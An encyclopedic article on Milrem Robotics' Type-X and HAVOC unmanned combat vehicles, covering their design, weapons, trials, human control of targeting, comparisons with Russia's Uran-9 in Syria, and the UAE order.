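# Milrem Robotics' Type-X and HAVOC robotic combat vehicles

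## Armed ground robots before 2020

The Type-X and HAVOC are large armed ground robots that the Estonian company Milrem Robotics designed to fight beside tanks and other armoured vehicles. The 2020 Type-X is a 12-tonne tracked vehicle, according to EDR Magazine's *Type-X* (2020). HAVOC is a 15-tonne eight-wheeled vehicle with a 30 mm gun, according to New Atlas' *Milrem cries HAVOC and lets slip a new robot of war* (2025).

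The Type-X and HAVOC are unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), land vehicles that carry no crew and run by remote control, their own software or both. A UGV that carries heavy weapons and keeps up with armoured units is called a robotic combat vehicle (RCV). Almost no vehicles fitted that description before 2020. Milrem had built a small, slow carrier. The closest earlier example was Russia's Uran-9, a large robot with a 30 mm gun, which performed poorly when deployed to Syria.

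### What an infantry fighting vehicle does in an attack

An infantry fighting vehicle (IFV) is a crewed armoured vehicle that carries infantry and supports them with an autocannon, a rapid-firing gun of roughly 20 to 50 mm calibre. *From Half-Track to Bradley* (Pirnie, 2022) traces the way armies use IFVs to the Second World War, when the American and German armies worked out how armoured infantry could operate closely with tanks, attacking either from their vehicles or on foot with the vehicles' guns in support. The vehicles have improved a great deal since then, but by Pirnie's account the doctrine has improved rather little.

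In a typical attack, the IFV carries a squad under armour to a point near the objective. The squad gets out and advances while the gun fires at the defenders to keep their heads down, which is called suppressive fire. Armchair General describes the Bradley, the American IFV, in these terms and warns that its role is to help the infantry reach the objective, which they then take, and not "to fight like a little tank". MilitarySpot's *Bradley* lists bunkers, tanks, other IFVs and attack helicopters among the gun's targets.

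A vehicle's crew can only suppress defenders they can see, and those defenders can usually shoot back. A vehicle supporting an infantry attack therefore has to stay exposed for as long as the infantry are moving, with a driver, a gunner and a commander inside. Armies would like to remove the crew from that position. EDR Magazine's article on the Type-X opens with an invented attack in which the supporting vehicle takes up a dangerous firing position, and the decision to send it there is easier because nobody is inside. The US Army's related idea was to send robots ahead of crewed vehicles as "scouts" and "escorts" (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

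Kuldar Väärsi, Milrem's founder and then its chief executive, told the defence publisher Janes that replacing a lost robot is "purely a logistical nuance". He was promoting his company's product, and the claim holds only for an army that can afford the replacements. It also overlooks the infantry fighting vehicle's other role, since a robot can take over the gun but the squad still needs transport. RAND's *Understanding Why a Ground Combat Vehicle That Carries Nine Dismounts Is Important* notes that the US Army has consistently wanted squads of at least nine soldiers, enough for two teams, and that even the Bradley cannot carry a full squad. EDR Magazine suggested pairing unmanned gun vehicles with lightly armed personnel carriers, which would keep people in the attack but put fewer of them behind the gun.

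### Who drives and who fires

Remote driving, autonomous driving and autonomous targeting are separate functions, and a vehicle can have one without the others. Descriptions of military robots often don't distinguish between them.

In remote driving, an operator steers the robot from a distance while watching video sent from its cameras over a radio link. The steering commands travel over the same link, so if it drops, the operator loses both the video and control of the robot.

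In autonomous driving, software steers the vehicle. The simplest form is follow-me, in which the robot trails a soldier or vehicle that its sensors are tracking. In waypoint navigation, the robot drives between coordinates entered by a person. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) catalogued 336 mobile military systems across land, sea and air and found some self-direction in 277, mostly of simple kinds like these. They doubted that waypoint navigation counts as autonomy at all.

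They also found that autonomous navigation was hardest on land. Air and sea have few obstacles, but on the ground the terrain changes from one metre to the next, and a robot meets people and other vehicles whose behaviour it cannot predict. Machine vision in 2017 was not good enough to cope, so ground robots relied on maps prepared in advance and could find their own way only in places that changed little. This suited them to guarding fences and hauling supplies. Enemies could also jam their satellite navigation.

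In autonomous targeting, software compares sensor data with stored signatures of known target types, such as the shape and height of a tank, and may also track and rank the matches. Boulanin and Verbruggen called this technology rudimentary: it recognised large, well-defined military objects, and its false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the weapon fires only after a person has approved the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Of the 154 systems in the survey with some autonomy in targeting, 49 could engage without a person's direct involvement. Most of those were defences against incoming projectiles, where a human would react too slowly.

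The Amstaff, a ground robot from the Israeli firm Automotive Robotic Industries, can patrol a perimeter on its own. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it as able to find targets by itself but not to engage them, so the vehicle drives itself but a person still has to decide whether to fire. Väärsi promised the same division for the Type-X, telling EDR Magazine that Milrem would always keep a person in the loop where a vehicle carried a weapon. A later dispute concerns what that person must know and do for the control to count as meaningful.

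### Milrem and the THeMIS

Väärsi founded Milrem in Tallinn in 2013. The company began work on its first UGV in late 2014 and showed it at a London arms fair in 2015 under the name THeMIS (Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System). The vehicle is a low load bed between two tracks, a little under 2.5 metres long and about 2 metres wide. It has a hybrid-electric drive, in which a diesel engine recharges the batteries that power the electric motors, so it can move quietly for a limited time.

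EDGE Group's *THeMIS CARGO CASEVAC*, a product page from the Emirati defence company that now owns most of Milrem, gives these figures for the current cargo version:

| Property | THeMIS |
|---|---|
| Weight | 1,650 kg |
| Payload | 750 kg rated, 1,200 kg maximum |
| Top speed | 20 km/h |
| Running time with diesel | up to 15 hours |
| Running time in silent mode, fully loaded | up to 1.5 hours |

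THeMIS can carry weapons. In February 2019 Milrem was working with the missile maker MBDA on a version to help soldiers on foot against threats including tanks, and Väärsi told Janes (2019) that the eventual aim was a live-firing trial. That spring, in the vehicle's first deployment, which focused less on firepower, Estonian troops took a THeMIS to Mali, where they were serving in Operation Barkhane, the French-led campaign against armed Islamist groups.

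Captain Taavi Karotamm of the Estonian Defence Forces' headquarters writes in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles on Operation Barkhane in Mali* that the soldiers began testing the THeMIS in May 2019 by moving supplies around a base near the city of Gao, while Milrem adapted the machine to heat, dust and sharp volcanic rock. On 22 July a suicide bomber's vehicle carrying nearly 200 kg of explosives blew up a couple of metres from the THeMIS. The robot's body took most of the damage, and it still worked. A new platoon arrived in August and took it on a foot patrol in Gao on 23 September. The soldiers drove it by remote control or coupled it to an armoured personnel carrier, and found that they did not have to change their tactics much. One practical worry was that the heavy robot could hurt children who ran up to look at it.

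Milrem Robotics' own summary, *THeMIS UGV Completes First Mali Deployment* (2020), covers the year to April 2020 and reports three platoons, 1,200 km and over 330 hours of operation. That is less than an hour of use a day, at an average speed below 4 km/h, a walking pace, though the hours may include time spent standing still. Lieutenant Colonel Sten Allik of the Defence Forces valued the robot's ability to carry half a tonne of water and ammunition to places where a personnel carrier would not fit, and listed a remotely operated weapon among the things the army would like to add. Mali was a fair test of whether a small UGV survives heat, rock and one large bomb, but it provides almost no evidence about armed robots because both accounts describe a robot used to carry supplies.

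The THeMIS was also too slow to accompany tanks, even with a bigger gun. Military Wiki's *Bradley Fighting Vehicle* gives the Bradley a top speed of 56 km/h. At top speed, a Bradley covers ten kilometres in about 11 minutes, while a THeMIS takes 30. Both would go slower across country, but the THeMIS would still fall behind, and an armoured column that waits for its slowest vehicle gives the enemy time to aim. Crews could instead leave the robot behind or carry it on a truck and unload it near the fighting. There it could support soldiers on foot, but it could not follow the vehicles once they moved on. Milrem gave the Type-X a planned road speed of 80 km/h for this reason.

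Software and sensors did carry over to the larger vehicles. According to Shephard's *Milrem puts THeMIS through its paces in Italy* (2020), Milrem demonstrated a THeMIS that year with its Intelligent Functions Integration Kit, which provides waypoint navigation and follow-me functions. The company said it could fit the kit to other unmanned vehicles. HAVOC uses the same kit (Santos, *Milrem Robotics launches Havoc combat UGV*, 2025). The functions in Shephard's report are all for driving, and none aims a gun.

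### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia had meanwhile tried a heavier machine, the Uran-9, which comes from the Kalashnikov group and is about the size of a small tank. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author is the same Sten Allik, lists its weapons as a 30 mm autocannon and a machine gun, with a choice of anti-tank missiles, thermobaric rockets and anti-aircraft missiles. The paper describes the vehicle's job as support and reconnaissance, never independent operations. The Uran-9 was faster than a THeMIS but still slow compared with an IFV. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, gives its speed as 22 mph (35 km/h) on roads and 15 mph (24 km/h) off them.

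In May 2018 the Russian military disclosed that it had tested the Uran-9 in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, had already presented the findings at a conference in St Petersburg in early April, so the trial must have taken place before then. The best account in English, which draws on Anisimov's presentation, is *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), by an analyst of the Russian military at the American research organisation CNA.

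The radio link was the worst problem. The designers intended operators to control the vehicle from up to 3 km away, but among low-rise buildings in Syria the range was only 300 to 500 metres, which put the operator well inside the fighting that the robot was meant to keep people out of. Operators lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two more. Bendett does not give the number of vehicles or their hours in action, so the failure rate is unknown. But the two longer failures would be serious even if they were rare, because the vehicle carried a 30 mm gun.

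A ground robot, unlike a drone overhead, has to work among buildings, which interfere with radio signals. Allik and colleagues mention two remedies: a cable, which can snag, and a drone that relays the signal from above, which works only where the enemy leaves drones alone. The robot could also carry on without its operator. They thought unreliable radio links might therefore lead Russia to delegate more of the decision to kill to robots than its own theorists were proposing.

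The sensors could detect and identify targets at no more than 2 km, a short distance for a vehicle with anti-tank missiles. Another optical device, meant to detect enemy sights and observation instruments, did not detect them and gave false signals. btvtinfo (2019), a blog on armoured vehicles that published an English version of the Russian findings, adds that the thermal sight failed twice and that the gunners' screens were monochrome and low-resolution.

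Accounts of the gun's failures differ slightly. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports six delays in firing and one complete failure, the btvtinfo rendering has "6 delays and failure of the gun", and Bendett mentions delays and failures without numbers. All three agree on the larger defect, the lack of stabilisation to hold the gun and sights on a target while the hull pitches and rolls. The Uran-9 therefore had to stop to shoot. Bendett points out that this was already visible in an earlier Russian publicity video, in which the machine guns fired on the move but the cannon fired only when the vehicle was standing still. The rollers and suspension springs were also unreliable.

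All of these accounts go back to Anisimov's presentation, so their agreement does little to confirm the figures. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) quotes a leaked BAE Systems assessment that likewise found sensors and weapons "useless" on the move and little autonomy once the signal was lost. But BAE, which builds the Bradley, is a competitor, and its analysts may have worked from the same Russian findings. A better reason to believe the figures is that they came from a defence ministry institute, which had no obvious motive to make a Russian weapon look worse than it was, although Bendett kept an "if true" in his summary.

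Anisimov concluded from the trial that such robots would be unable to take an effective part in ordinary combat for the next 10 to 15 years. He thought they might be used for one-off assaults on fixed, well-defended positions, with repair crews close by. They should always work with other units, he argued, because a breakdown would otherwise endanger the mission. He also doubted that an operator at a safe distance, watching several camera feeds, could understand events fast enough to respond, even with better stabilisers.

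Russia went ahead with the Uran-9 anyway. Task & Purpose reported that Kalashnikov's general director later said the army had adopted it. Allik and colleagues cite a September 2018 report of an upgrade that doubled its thermobaric rockets from six to twelve, though the extra rockets did not improve its radio link. Milrem began work on the Type-X at about the same time. Väärsi told EDR Magazine in 2020 that the development programme proper had started around two years earlier, after a customer he would not name showed definite interest.

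## The Type-X from first design to the UAE order, 2020 to early 2024

Milrem revealed the Type-X in May 2020, while it was still building the first prototype. The company had planned to show a mock-up at Eurosatory, the Paris arms fair, but the pandemic kept visitors away, so the fullest early account of the design is Väärsi's interview with EDR Magazine. Väärsi wanted a vehicle that could keep up with tanks and IFVs. Most of the design follows from that aim and from the absence of a crew.

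### Why it weighs a third as much as an IFV

The Type-X is 6 metres long, 2.9 metres wide and 2.2 metres high to the top of its turret, and Milrem gives its weight as 12 tonnes. EDR Magazine compared it with the CV90, a Swedish infantry fighting vehicle that is 6.8 metres long, 3.2 metres wide and 2.8 metres high and weighs 35 to 37 tonnes, depending on the version. The Type-X is nearly as long and wide but weighs about a third as much. Unlike the CV90, it doesn't need armour to protect a crew and a squad of infantry.

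A light vehicle needs less power to go fast. According to EDR Magazine, IFVs typically have 18 to 20 kilowatts (kW) per tonne, a ratio that a 12-tonne vehicle reaches with 215 to 240 kW and a 35-tonne CV90 with 630 to 700 kW. Milrem had not disclosed the motors' actual output, but it claimed a road speed of 80 km/h and a range of 600 km.

Like the THeMIS, the vehicle has a hybrid-electric drive. It is a series hybrid, so the diesel engine only charges the batteries and never turns the tracks. According to Milrem Robotics' *Product Brochure*, the batteries cover the peaks in demand, so the engine can be smaller and run at its most efficient speed. The operators can also switch the engine off, and Milrem claimed that the vehicle could then drive silently for an hour or carry out silent surveillance for 24 hours while parked.

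Milrem chose rubber tracks from Soucy because steel ones would have removed much of that silence. Rubber tracks also cause less vibration in the electronics. EDR Magazine expected the Type-X's ground pressure to be less than half that of an IFV, which helps in snow and mud. The engine is at the back, where its heat is harder for an enemy to detect.

Väärsi called the height a key design feature because it lets the vehicle fit inside a C-130 Hercules, a common military transport aircraft that cannot lift a CV90. A C-130J can carry one Type-X, an A400M two, and a C-17 five or six. Milrem also designed the vehicle for parachute drops, though only when fitted with a gun of 30 mm or smaller, according to the company statement in Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics Rolls Out New Type-X RCV* (2021).

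It is unclear what the 12 tonnes includes. Milrem's brochure lists the 12-tonne weight separately from a maximum payload of 4.1 tonnes. TankHistoria's *The Type-X* treats 12 tonnes as the base weight, which would put a fully loaded vehicle at about 16. But according to *Milrem Robotics revealed Type-X RCV with John Cockerill CPWS II turret* (Valpolini, 2020), Milrem designed the vehicle to deploy at under 12 tonnes, apparently with a turret. At 16 tonnes, EDR Magazine's estimate of motor power would give it only 13 to 15 kW per tonne, and the Type-X might struggle to keep up with IFVs across country.

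Accounts of the armour differ too. On NATO's scale, Level 1 protection stops ordinary rifle bullets and Level 4 stops armour-piercing rounds from a 14.5 mm heavy machine gun. Väärsi told EDR Magazine that the chassis had only Level 1 protection but the turret had Level 4, because the mission depended on the gun. Milrem's brochure lists Level 4 against bullets and artillery and Level 1 against mines. It doesn't distinguish between turret and chassis, and it says protection depends on payload and mission. Uncrewed Systems Technology reported around the start of 2024 that the vehicle was certified to the brochure's levels. The accounts may differ because the design changed or because buyers can add armour. If the chassis has only Level 1 protection, a heavy machine gun could stop the vehicle, which Milrem intends for the most dangerous position in an attack.

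### Weapons proposed, fitted and fired

Milrem builds the vehicle, and other companies supply the unmanned turret, which an operator aims and fires through cameras and a data link. From the start, Milrem advertised the Type-X as able to carry guns of up to 50 mm, and EDR Magazine reported that the light chassis would not affect accuracy at that calibre, even on the move. That is a strong claim, because the same gun rocks a 12-tonne vehicle more than a 35-tonne one.

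The first turret announced for the Type-X, in June 2020, was the CPWS II from John Cockerill Defense. It takes a 25 mm or light 30 mm gun and, optionally, anti-tank missiles such as Javelin or Spike. Its roof opens so that soldiers can reload it from outside. According to Rovery, in *Milrem Robotics unveils Type-X RCV with CPWS II turret*, it typically holds up to 150 rounds of 25 mm ammunition, and the robot must return to people who can reload it when these run out. Simon Haye, John Cockerill's marketing chief, suggested convoy escort and base defence as realistic first roles, which are much easier than keeping up with tanks in an attack.

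Milrem showed this combination in Abu Dhabi in February 2021, where Väärsi said the company had designed the system specifically for the region's requirements (Milrem Robotics, 2021). Later that year it offered much the same vehicle to northern Europe as the Nordic Robotic Wingman, which would combine the Type-X with Protector remote turrets from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Kongsberg would choose the turret to suit each buyer. The partners again promised guns of up to 50 mm, along with anti-tank missiles and a tethered drone to give the operators a view from above.

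They went on to test the RT40 turret, which takes a 30 or 40 mm gun. *Kongsberg tests RT40 Protector weapon station on Type-X* (Stronell) gives its weight as 2,450 kg, about 60% of the maximum payload in Milrem's brochure. The brochure also lists an optional launcher for UVision's Hero loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. At Eurosatory in 2022, Milrem added a bulldozer blade, a gunshot detector and a laser warning system. A company representative explained, "It's because it's something new" (quoted in Stronell, 2022, *Eurosatory 2022*).

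| Equipment | Furthest stage reported by January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Kongsberg RT40 turret with 30 mm gun | Fired in June 2022 |
| CPWS II turret | Fitted and exhibited |
| Bulldozer blade, gunshot detector, laser warning | Fitted and exhibited |
| 50 mm gun | Proposed |
| Anti-tank missiles | Proposed |
| Launcher for Hero loitering munitions | Proposed |
| Drone on a cable | Proposed |

### An attack with four robots

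Milrem describes the Type-X as a wingman, an unmanned vehicle that works alongside crewed ones and takes the more dangerous positions.

Four robots and four armoured personnel carriers full of infantry set out to attack a village. On the road, the robots drive behind the carriers in follow-me mode with their diesel engines running. The carriers stop a few kilometres from the village because their engines would give the attack away, and the robots continue on battery power. The operators sit in another vehicle further back, out of the defenders' sight but within radio range.

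A driver steers each robot to a place with a view of the village, such as the edge of a wood. The gunner searches for defenders through the turret's day and thermal cameras and measures the distance to them with a laser. Once the guns open fire, the defenders have to take cover or shoot back at the robots. The carriers then bring up the infantry, who get out and advance on foot. As the soldiers near the houses, the gunners shift their fire to targets further away. If a missile destroys one robot, the other three keep firing.

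The infantry are most exposed while they cross the open ground, when their covering fire depends on a radio link. Unlike a crew inside an IFV, a remote gunner cannot keep shooting if the radio fails. In Syria, buildings cut the control range of the Uran-9 to a few hundred metres. The gunner also has to use a screen to tell friendly soldiers from defenders. According to SPARTANAT's *DSEI 2023* (2023), Milrem showed the Type-X in September 2023 with Vegvisir, a mixed-reality system that combines the ordinary and thermal cameras into one all-round view and needs less bandwidth. This might ease Anisimov's worry about operators who have to watch several camera feeds, but the article relies on the maker's claims and has no results from operators.

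Robots also change how many people the attack needs. In 2020 each Type-X needed two operators, a driver and a gunner. Väärsi planned to hand more of the driving to software until each vehicle needed only one person, who would be responsible for the weapon. An IFV has a crew of three and also carries infantry, whereas a force using robots needs separate carriers for its infantry. The last column of this table assumes two crew members per carrier.

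| Four gun vehicles | Crew or operators | People inside the gun vehicles, excluding infantry | Total with carrier crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFVs | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Type-X, two operators each | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Type-X, one operator each | 4 | 0 | 12 |

Counting only the gun vehicles, the robots need four fewer people than the IFVs at first and eight fewer later. With the carriers included, they need four more at first and the same number later. The command vehicles also need drivers. Milrem's illustrations show a command post with four operators, so four robots would need two such posts at first. An army that replaced its IFVs would therefore move people out of the most dangerous vehicles but would not reduce the number it needs by much. Paratroopers or other infantry without IFVs would benefit more, since they would gain an extra autocannon for each pair of operators.

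Reducing the number of operators to one depends on software that can drive cross-country with little human help. Boulanin and Verbruggen had found this kind of navigation the hardest.

### What the tests measured

Väärsi had told EDR Magazine to expect mobility tests in September 2020 and firing tests soon after. The mobility tests began in October on a testing field in Estonia, according to Rovery's *Milrem Robotics Type-X RCV passes mobility testing*. On 7 January 2021, Milrem announced that the vehicle had passed the first of them. The announcement did not give measured speeds, distances or slopes, or say whether the vehicle broke down. Väärsi said the company was testing against customer requirements for a proof of concept, but Milrem did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they were to meet. Tests of waypoint navigation, obstacle detection and driving in formation were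 to follow in early 2021.

Milrem also promised a new way to drive by remote control at higher speeds, which it later named Indirect Drive. Delay is one of the main difficulties. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h, the top speed Milrem gives for rough ground, has travelled about seven metres by the time the driver sees the image. Milrem does not explain in its announcements how Indirect Drive works or how much delay it can tolerate.

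The first live firing took place on 8 June 2022 at the Poček training ground in Slovenia, some 20 months after the mobility tests began. The Type-X fired a 30 mm Bushmaster cannon from an RT40 turret. The firing was part of a sales and support event for users of Kongsberg's turrets. Kongsberg's *Successful live fire demonstration in Slovenia* (2022) describes a narrated display, with several other vehicles, for customers, partners and support staff from 26 countries. The targets were static cars and armoured vehicles, according to New Atlas' *Robotic tank proves itself in successful live-fire test*.

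The two companies called the firing a success. Their announcement (Valpolini, 2022, *KONGSBERG and Milrem Robotics perform first live firing from the Type-X*) gives no ranges, hit rates or delays between command and shot, and does not mention whether the vehicle was moving. The firing showed that the chassis could carry the turret and that the gun worked on it, but not whether the Type-X had avoided the Uran-9's problems with stabilisation and radio contact. In 2023, SPARTANAT repeated a claim that the vehicle and turret had been through "multiple firing trials" together, but also gave no results.

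Väärsi told the Estonian outlet AM that European armed forces might use the Type-X more widely in five to ten years, or between 2027 and 2032 (AM's *VIDEOD* (2022)).

The British Army tried the vehicle the following winter. A government notice on Find a Tender scheduled the trial for 6 to 17 February 2023 at Bovington in Dorset, to learn how useful heavy UGVs currently were in armoured combat, by day and night, against a well-equipped enemy. UK Defence Journal's *British Army trials heavy uncrewed ground vehicles* lists Elbit's Robust and Rheinmetall's Wiesel as the other entrants, and speed, difficult terrain and communications among the criteria. TankHistoria's writers watched the Type-X there and were struck by how little noise it made even at high speed, but noticed that its operators were following close behind in a van. That was sensible for a trial, but it meant the drive revealed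 little about how the link would work at combat distances.

### The claim about cost

In 2020 Milrem said that a Type-X would cost between a third and a half as much as a conventional IFV. EDR Magazine reported the claim without giving a price for either vehicle. By January 2021 the company was saying only that the cost was "significantly lower".

A smaller vehicle without a crew compartment could well be cheaper to build than an IFV. But the turret, gun and sights may be the same, so most of the saving would have to come from the chassis. The buyer also needs control stations and a carrier for the infantry. Milrem claims that the Type-X costs a third to half as much as an IFV. If so, the carrier and a share of a command post would have to cost less than the remaining half to two-thirds for the combination to be cheaper.

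The claim is stronger when applied to losses, because an army could replace two or three robots for the price of one IFV and would lose no crew. But it should expect to lose robots more often, because they have lighter armour and take the most exposed positions. If it lost them more than two or three times as often as it would have lost IFVs, it would spend more on replacements. Milrem also expected the rubber tracks, hybrid drive and easily replaceable parts to reduce maintenance costs, but no army was running a fleet of the vehicles, so the savings were unconfirmed.

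### EDGE Group and the Emirati order

Developing the vehicle and expanding the company took more money than Milrem had. On 15 February 2023, after a year-long search for an investor, it announced that the state-owned EDGE Group from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had bought a majority stake. ERR News' *UAE investor buys majority stake in Estonian robotic vehicle manufacturer* reports that Väärsi put EDGE's share at 50%. Since 50% is not a majority, he may have been rounding, or the agreement may have given EDGE control in some other way. EDGE Group's *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics* lists the other shareholders as the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, Väärsi himself, and Estonian private investors, including employees.

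Väärsi valued the company in the hundreds of millions of euros. He said it would stay in Tallinn, grow from 200 to 500 people in three years and expand its range from two vehicles to six or seven. The sale later drew criticism over who controls the technology.

The Type-X won its first large order within a year. On 24 January 2024, at an unmanned systems exhibition in Abu Dhabi, EDGE announced that the UAE's defence ministry had ordered 20 tracked RCVs and 40 THeMIS vehicles. EDGE did not name the RCV model, but Defense Update identified it as the Type-X, which Milrem later renamed Vector. According to EDR Magazine's *EDGE Group to Supply World’s Largest Combat UGV Order to the UAE* (2024), the RCVs were to have 30 mm MK44 cannons. Some of the THeMIS vehicles would carry lighter 30 mm guns and indirect-fire weapons, and others would carry radars, cameras and shot detectors. Although both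 guns are 30 mm, the MK44's cartridge case is 173 mm long, against 113 mm for the gun on the THeMIS, so it holds more propellant.

Binnie (2024) noted in *UMEX 2024* that EDGE gave no contract value. The figure of more than $200 million comes from Shephard Media's *Milrem to supply large armed UGVs under a $200 million deal* and also appears in Boguslavsky's (2024) *Milrem Robotics to Supply Dozens of Robotic Combat vehicles to the UAE*.

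That total is not enough to check Milrem's claim about cost. Dividing $200 million by the 60 vehicles gives an average of $3.3 million, but the order mixes 12-tonne RCVs with THeMIS vehicles that weigh less than two tonnes. If each THeMIS costs $1 million with its equipment, $160 million remains, or $8 million for each RCV. If each THeMIS costs $2 million, the figure falls to $6 million. These estimates leave out the training and trials that the contract also covers. If those cost $40 million, each RCV would cost $2 million less. The buyer's government also owns EDGE, so another army might pay a different price.

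The trials are central to the contract. Milrem was to lead an "experimentation and trial programme" to integrate the robots into the UAE's forces, and a company official told Shephard Media that the vehicles would form a tactical unit for working out how to use them in operations. At about the same time, Uncrewed Systems Technology called the Type-X production-ready, while Defense Update described the RCV as still under development, which fits a trial order better. Airforce Technology (2024) pointed out that critics considered armed UGVs immature, citing Russia's tests, and that meaningful human oversight of the UAE's vehicles would still depend on an operator connected by a network. The 20 RCVs were enough for five groups of four, and EDGE said a larger order would follow if the trials succeeded.

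## HAVOC, Vector and the lessons of the war in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

While the UAE waited for its tracked robots, Milrem began work on a wheeled one. Patrick Shepherd, its chief sales officer, discussed the company's plans in London shortly after the Emirati order of January 2024, and Shephard's *Milrem to supply more vehicles to Ukraine* reported that the company would use the Type-X in developing an 8x8, a vehicle with eight driven wheels. Milrem later promised to unveil it within six months, according to Shephard's *Milrem to unveil new 8x8 UGV as THeMIS backlog grows*.

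HAVOC appeared only as a full-size mock-up at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, in February 2025, as Shephard's *Milrem releases Havoc details and teases with news of another platform coming* (2025) reported. Milrem launched it in Europe that September at DSEI, the London arms fair. By then the company had finished a prototype and tested its mobility and automatic navigation, according to Shephard's *Milrem’s Havoc 8×8 robot to undergo live firing trials next year* (2025).

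### Eight wheels instead of two tracks

Milrem intends HAVOC for much the same job as the Type-X, as a wingman to tanks and IFVs, and the two vehicles share parts. Milrem's owner, EDGE Group, publishes figures for both in *HAVOC 8 X 8 RCV* and *T-RCV*. T-RCV is a later name for the Type-X.

| | HAVOC | Type-X / T-RCV |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, height | 6.8 × 2.8 × 2.7 m | 6.0 × 2.9 × 2.2 m |
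| Weight | about 15 t without payload | 12 t with payload |
| Maximum payload | 5 t | 5 t |
| Top speed on roads | 110 km/h | 80 km/h |

It is still unclear what the tracked vehicle's 12 tonnes includes, since counting a 5-tonne payload would leave only 7 tonnes for the chassis. Early reports also differed on HAVOC's weight. ERR News' *Estonia's Milrem launches HAVOC 8x8 robotic combat vehicle (RCV)* (2025) put it at around 12 tonnes empty. Barone (2025), in *Milrem's new UGV HAVOC marks a step forward in electrification*, gave a maximum of 20 tonnes including 5 tonnes of payload, which implies 15 tonnes without payload, the figure in later reports.

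Wheels help HAVOC mainly on roads. At top speed it would cover 100 km in 55 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for the Type-X. Milrem gives the same off-road speed, 50 km/h, for both vehicles. HAVOC can also turn almost on the spot, although its normal turning radius is 10 metres.

Wheels usually exert more ground pressure than tracks, although Barone also credits them with exerting less. If each of HAVOC's tyres touches a patch of ground 30 by 40 cm, the eight tyres together rest on about one square metre. Two tracks, each 40 cm wide and touching the ground along 3.5 metres, rest on 2.8 square metres. On those rough assumptions, a 20-tonne HAVOC presses on the ground almost five times as hard as a 12-tonne Type-X. An army that expects to fight in mud or snow has a reason to prefer tracks, even though they are slower on the way there.

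Reports differ on HAVOC's range. Shephard gives up to 600 km. Santos reports that Shepherd told Janes the vehicle could run for up to 15 hours, covering more than 600 km off-road or 1,000 km on roads. Those distances imply average speeds of 40 and 67 km/h, which are plausible given its top speeds, but neither distance comes from a published test.

Milrem fits the same driving software and sensors to the THeMIS. The kit combines day and thermal cameras with lidar, which maps the ground ahead in three dimensions by timing reflected laser pulses. Sharing it should save development money, and experience with the smaller THeMIS should carry over to the larger vehicle, although a fault that matters little at 20 km/h could wreck a vehicle at 50 km/h.

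For the UAE trials, Milrem agreed to fit 20 THeMIS vehicles with a rival kit from SteerAI, an Abu Dhabi company, instead of its own software, according to Mönch's *Milrem Robotics partners with SteerAI to power unmanned vehicles* (2025). Väärsi praised SteerAI's work and said that Milrem knew how hard it was to develop reliable military navigation. The customer may also have wanted a local supplier.

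### From a tank's wingman to an anti-drone vehicle

The mock-up at IDEX carried a turret with a 30 mm gun. Milrem's video showed other roof modules, including an anti-tank missile launcher, a mortar and radars, and Barone also lists a minelayer. Shepherd said the vehicle could take a gun of up to 57 mm. These were proposals, and a 57 mm gun may not fire accurately from a chassis that can carry it.

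Accounts differ on which gun the HAVOC carried at DSEI. Milrem's announcement, published in ASDNews as *Milrem Robotics Launches the HAVOC RCV in Europe at DSEI* (2025), names Kongsberg's Medium Calibre Turret. Army Recognition's *HAVOC Robotic Combat Vehicle Combines Firepower and Protection* (2025) describes that turret with a 30 mm cannon. Santos, who was also at the launch, reports a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun. The confusion may arise because Kongsberg uses the name Protector for both its machine-gun mounts and its turrets. Milrem's announcement supports the 30 mm account.

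The second weapon, according to all the reports, is a small anti-drone missile from the Estonian company Frankenburg Technologies. EDGE Group lists a range of up to 2,000 metres, a ceiling of at least 1,500 metres and a 400-gram warhead. It also claims a success rate of at least 70% against targets lighter than 150 kg and slower than 200 km/h. The missile receives its target's coordinates before launch and then needs no satellite navigation or outside guidance, so jamming the vehicle's radio would not divert it.

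Barone describes a version of HAVOC with three of these missiles beside the gun. If each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target and the results are independent, three missiles fired at one drone would destroy it 97% of the time. But one missile fired at each of three drones would destroy all three only 34% of the time. The range also shrinks where trees or buildings hide a low-flying drone. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 72 seconds to cover 2,000 metres but only 11 seconds to cover the last 300.

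Milrem's customers were asking for this kind of protection because of the war in Ukraine. Both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers into a target using an onboard camera. Paul Clayton, Milrem's director of industrial partnerships, told Army Technology's *Milrem to roll out more than 100 THeMIS UGVs for Ukraine* (2025) that a vehicle the size of a THeMIS was "a high priority for the enemy". Seen from above, HAVOC is nearly four times as large as a THeMIS.

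At Eurosatory in June 2026 Milrem showed HAVOC with a turret from the American company Moog. Army Recognition's *MOOG and Milrem Create Robotic Air Defense Shield* (2026) lists a radio jammer, a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and two kinds of missile canister, with a tethered drone to find targets beyond the vehicle's view. The jammer costs almost nothing to use but works only on drones that depend on radio, and many drones in Ukraine use a fibre-optic cable instead. The cannon can shoot those down at short range with shells that explode when they pass close to a target. The vehicle can then keep its expensive missiles for targets that the gun cannot reach.

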